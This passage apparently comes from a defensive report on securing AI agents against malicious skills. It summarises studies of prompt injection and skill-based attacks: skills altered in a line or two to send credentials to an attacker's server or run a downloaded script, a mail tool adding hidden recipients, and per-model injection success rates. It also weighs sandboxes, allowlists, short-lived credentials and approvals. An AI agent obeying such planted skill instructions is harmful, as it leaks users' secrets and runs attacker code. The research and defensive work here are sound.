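The software around the model could stop some of these attacks by checking what a skill's text would make the agent do. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?*, tested whether it does so in 11 open-source agents, including OpenClaw, Cline and Qwen Code. They searched each agent's source code for paths from a skill's text to a sensitive operation, such as running a command, reading a file or contacting a server. They then generated test skills containing a unique marker and ran them. They counted a path as a vulnerability if the marker reached the operation and the run produced a visible harmful effect, such as disclosing the contents of a test file.

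Wang and colleagues confirmed 104 vulnerabilities, 49 of which let a skill's author run commands. They accept that skills may run commands, which some developers would say is their purpose, but only if one of three conditions holds: the software has validated the text for that operation, the user has agreed to that kind of use, or the software still has a record at that point that the text came from a skill. None of the 104 paths met any of these conditions.

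The researchers next installed 633 real skills from marketplaces and official repositories. Instead of a marker, they looked for distinctive addresses, commands and file names from each skill. In 743 of 2,963 runs (25.1 percent), one of these reached a sensitive operation through a path they had already confirmed was vulnerable.

That quarter could include harmless skills, such as one that has the agent contact the skill's own online service. The result matters because the agent would handle an attacker's address the same way. To demonstrate this, the researchers made altered copies of 15 skills, mostly by replacing a web address with one they controlled. Ten of the copies needed changes to no more than two lines. One copy sent a full set of credentials to the researchers' server, and another downloaded and ran their script. Someone who took over a publisher's account could make the same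 small edit in an update.

The study used one model, deepseek-v4-flash, and let the agents act without approval wherever the settings allowed it. The researchers chose the 15 skills because they contained suitable addresses or commands, so the results don't show what share of all skills an attacker could convert as easily.

### Giving fetched text less authority

AI developers have tried to address prompt injection by ranking the sources of instructions. In an instruction hierarchy, the developer's standing instructions come first, the user's request second, and text that tools return, such as web pages, last. Developers train the model to follow the higher source when two conflict.

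*On Task, Off Track* (2026) gives some evidence of how well recent models ignore instructions in the lowest group. It used AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in areas such as banking and travel, to test two versions of an attack. One had a fixed malicious goal, and the other was meant to produce a wrong result close to what the user had asked for. The test also included Meta-SecAlign, a model trained by its developers specifically to ignore instructions in data.

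| Model | Fixed goal, one attempt | Goal close to the task, one attempt | Goal close to the task, three attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.7% | 3.4% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.0% | 5.4% | 10.9% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 1.6% | 9.6% | 21.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 13.7% | 32.4% |

These models almost never pursued the fixed goal, but they were much easier to mislead when the planted goal resembled the task. An attacker can usually make a malicious skill's instructions relevant to the task, because the agent loads the skill only when the task calls for it.

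It is also hard to decide where a skill should rank in authority. If it ranks with the user, the ranking gives no protection. If it ranks with web pages, the agent should ignore its instructions, which makes the skill useless. A rank in between helps only when the skill's instructions conflict with the user's. Someone who asks an agent to fill in a PDF form rarely tells it not to upload the form to a stranger's server, so a skill with an instruction to upload it creates no conflict.

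Ranking works better for text that a skill fetches, because that text can supply facts without having the authority to make the agent install something. AIR's landing-page skill described the page it linked to as the ground truth, in an attempt to raise that page's rank. Agents would therefore need a rule that a skill can't pass its authority to another source, and their software would have to record where each piece of text came from. This rule would also have stopped Moltbook's heartbeat from working.

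The agents that Wang and colleagues examined tended to give skills more authority. OpenClaw's standing instructions tell the model to find the matching skill and follow it. In three agents, the software relaxed its checks on things that came from a skill. Qwen Code, for example, automatically approves the tools that a skill lists as allowed, and OpenClaw has a setting to trust any program bundled with a skill.

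The researchers also pasted the text of their successful test skills into ordinary user messages. Only 33 of the 104 attacks still worked, so the same text had less effect when it appeared to come from the user. Part of this gap may be chance, because the researchers had searched for text that worked as a skill and then only reused it as a message. They found that the other attacks failed because the agent took a different route or used different inputs, and they saw no sign that the model had refused.

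### Separate accounts and sandboxes

A malicious skill can steal only the passwords that the agent can reach. If the agent had run under its own account, with access to only one project, the program that the Paperclip skills installed would have found very little.

Without the user's logins, the agent can no longer publish code, read email or manage cloud servers through the user's accounts. The user has to create a limited account for each of these jobs or do them personally. The OpenClaw users who connected the agent to their private email could have given it a separate address and forwarded only the messages it needed.

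A sandbox restricts which files, programs and devices the agent can use, and the operating system enforces those restrictions whatever the model decides. A disposable sandbox would have contained the TrojanPony malware when an agent started it, because the malware could not have changed the user's antivirus settings or survived on the machine after a restart. It would have done less against the ClawHavoc skills, because many of them asked the user to install a program, and the sandbox would not have protected anyone who installed it outside. The sandbox can also make the skills folder read-only to stop skills from altering themselves, as in SkillHarm, though then an agent can't improve its own skills.

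Sandboxes make agents somewhat slower and less convenient to use. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews 39 papers on such controls. One describes IsolateGPT, a system that separates an agent's third-party components and lets them interact only through defined channels. IsolateGPT added less than 30 percent to the running time of most test queries. The inconvenience may be a bigger obstacle, since a sandboxed agent can't use a program or open a neighboring project unless someone grants access. None of the 11 agents in the study by Wang and colleagues had a sandbox turned on by default.

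A sandbox may also treat all of the user's skills alike. According to the blog post *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain*, version 0.147.0 of OpenAI's Codex applies its sandbox to a whole session. A carefully reviewed plugin therefore has the same permissions as an unknown one, and skills that are harmless on their own can do damage together. The post recommends running untrusted plugins in their own sessions, with read-only access.

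Some sandboxes can also undo an agent's actions. Rashidi describes a design that groups them into reversible units and that rolled back every one in its developers' own evaluation. This helps against a skill that deletes or locks files, but it can't undo the leak of a password that has already been sent off the machine.

### Network limits and short-lived credentials

Limiting an agent to a list of approved addresses makes it harder for a malicious skill to send out stolen data. Such a list would have blocked the Paperclip attack at two points, because the attacker's server both supplied the program and received the credentials. It would also have blocked the replacement addresses in the 15 altered skills, as long as the list was stored outside the skill and didn't change with it.

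The user or administrator has to choose the list of approved addresses correctly. For AIR's landing-page skill, a list based on Google's own documentation would have kept the agent away from the look-alike site, but a list copied from the skill itself would have allowed that site.

Approved services can carry stolen data too. Users installed postmark-mcp to send email, so blocking unknown websites wouldn't have helped if its blind copies went out through the same mail service as the originals. Stopping them would have required limiting who could receive messages through that service, which is practical for a company that writes only to known customers but not for most people.

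Network limits hinder research tasks most, because the agent can't know in advance which sites it will need. A user can let the agent browse freely in a session without private files, then pass the findings to a second session that has the files but can reach only a short list of addresses. This is slower, and the findings may still contain a planted instruction, but the second session has few places to send data.

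Short-lived credentials are less useful to an attacker who steals them. If the leaked master key in the LiteLLM attack had expired after an hour, it would probably have been useless by the time the attackers tried it. Rashidi describes a system called PORTICO that goes further, withdrawing each permission as soon as the agent finishes the subtask that required it. For example, an agent could get access to a mailbox to send one completed form and lose that access before starting the next job.

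Short credential lifetimes didn't stop the TanStack attacker, who was already inside a running job, so each credential also has to be narrow, such as one that lets an agent read one repository but not publish from it. Short lifetimes may also make long tasks fail if a credential expires partway through. Heartbeats are especially awkward because nobody is present to approve a new credential, so the software has to issue one automatically at each run. A malicious instruction that arrives during that run can use it.

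### Permissions that the software enforces

Koi found a weather skill on ClawHub that stole keys. The theft would have failed at the first step if the skill had declared only that it contacted a weather service and the agent's software had rejected everything the skill hadn't declared.

Rashidi reports that one such system, the Open Agent Passport, reduced attackers' success rate from 74.6 percent to zero under a strict policy. The system checks each tool request against the policy before the request takes effect. Its developers assume that nobody has compromised the checking software. Someone also has to write the policy. AgentBound, which applies permissions like those of Android apps to MCP servers, saves work by deriving the policy from the server's source code. But if the code is malicious, the policy may permit the malicious behavior, so a person still needs to compare the policy with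 what the server is supposed to do.

A missing permission stops a legitimate skill in the middle of a task, so skill authors who want to avoid complaints may request more permissions than their skills need. A user might then have to choose between a skill that requires full network access and no skill at all.

Existing products don't always enforce the settings they offer. Wang and colleagues repeated 89 of their attacks on the eight agents with configurable approval settings, using the strictest settings that worked without a user present, and 31 still succeeded. In nine cases, the user's rule covered the action but the software never checked the rule. Kimi Code CLI, for example, accepted rules against running commands and changing files but didn't load them at startup.

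In the other 22 cases, the settings didn't cover the operation. OpenClaw's file tools accounted for 19 of these cases, because its approvals applied to commands but not to those tools. Several products treated reading as safe, although reading a file of passwords is often the first step in stealing them. Hermes Agent blocked its command-line tool, but its file search tool started a separate command line. Developers could close such gaps by running the check whenever any program starts or any file opens, instead of attaching it to particular tools.

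Three of the eight agents, OpenCode, Cline and Mistral Vibe, stopped all 26 of the attacks that had worked on them before. This encouraging result somewhat overstates how well approvals work in general. Across all eight agents, 58 attacks failed under the strict settings, but only 40 were recorded as blocked. The other 18 didn't happen again in that run and might succeed in another.

Rules work better when they list what an agent may do rather than what it may not. Rashidi cites a study of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub, in which 69.0 to 98.6 percent of the lists had gaps, depending on the kind of gap. A gap in a list of permitted commands blocks a harmless command that the list's author forgot, and users will notice that quickly.

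### Asking the user first

Asking the user to confirm is most useful before an action that nobody can undo, such as sending money, publishing a file or running a newly downloaded program. A prompt showing the address of the Paperclip attacker's program might have made some users stop. But people also approve bad requests, as someone did with the poisoned package in the intrusion Mandiant described.

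For approval to help, the user also has to see what the tool will actually do. An agent using the malicious postmark-mcp could have shown the user the full email and asked for approval, and the email would have looked right because the tool added the hidden recipient afterwards. The confirmation would have to come from the mail service, which has the final list of recipients.

A prompt can also come too late to protect the user. Rashidi checked two flaws in Claude Code against the US government's vulnerability database. Versions before 1.0.111 could run a project's code before the user had accepted the prompt asking whether to trust the project. Until Anthropic fixed the second flaw in version 2.0.65, a malicious repository could extract data, including the user's Anthropic API keys, before the user confirmed that they trusted the repository.

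The main drawback of confirmation is that the agent has to wait. An assistant that needs approval for every command can't work overnight, and frequent requests lead to approval fatigue. Rashidi describes YoloFS, whose developers reviewed 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks and found that users often had to choose between giving the agent unlimited file access and being constantly interrupted.

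YoloFS instead records an agent's file changes in a staging area, where the user can inspect or reverse them. With the PDF skill, the agent could read the form, try several ways of filling it in and produce a finished copy without asking the user, who would review only the result. Outgoing email could also wait in a drafts folder. Holding email for review would suit someone who sends a few forms a week, but not a business that relies on its agent to answer customers within minutes.
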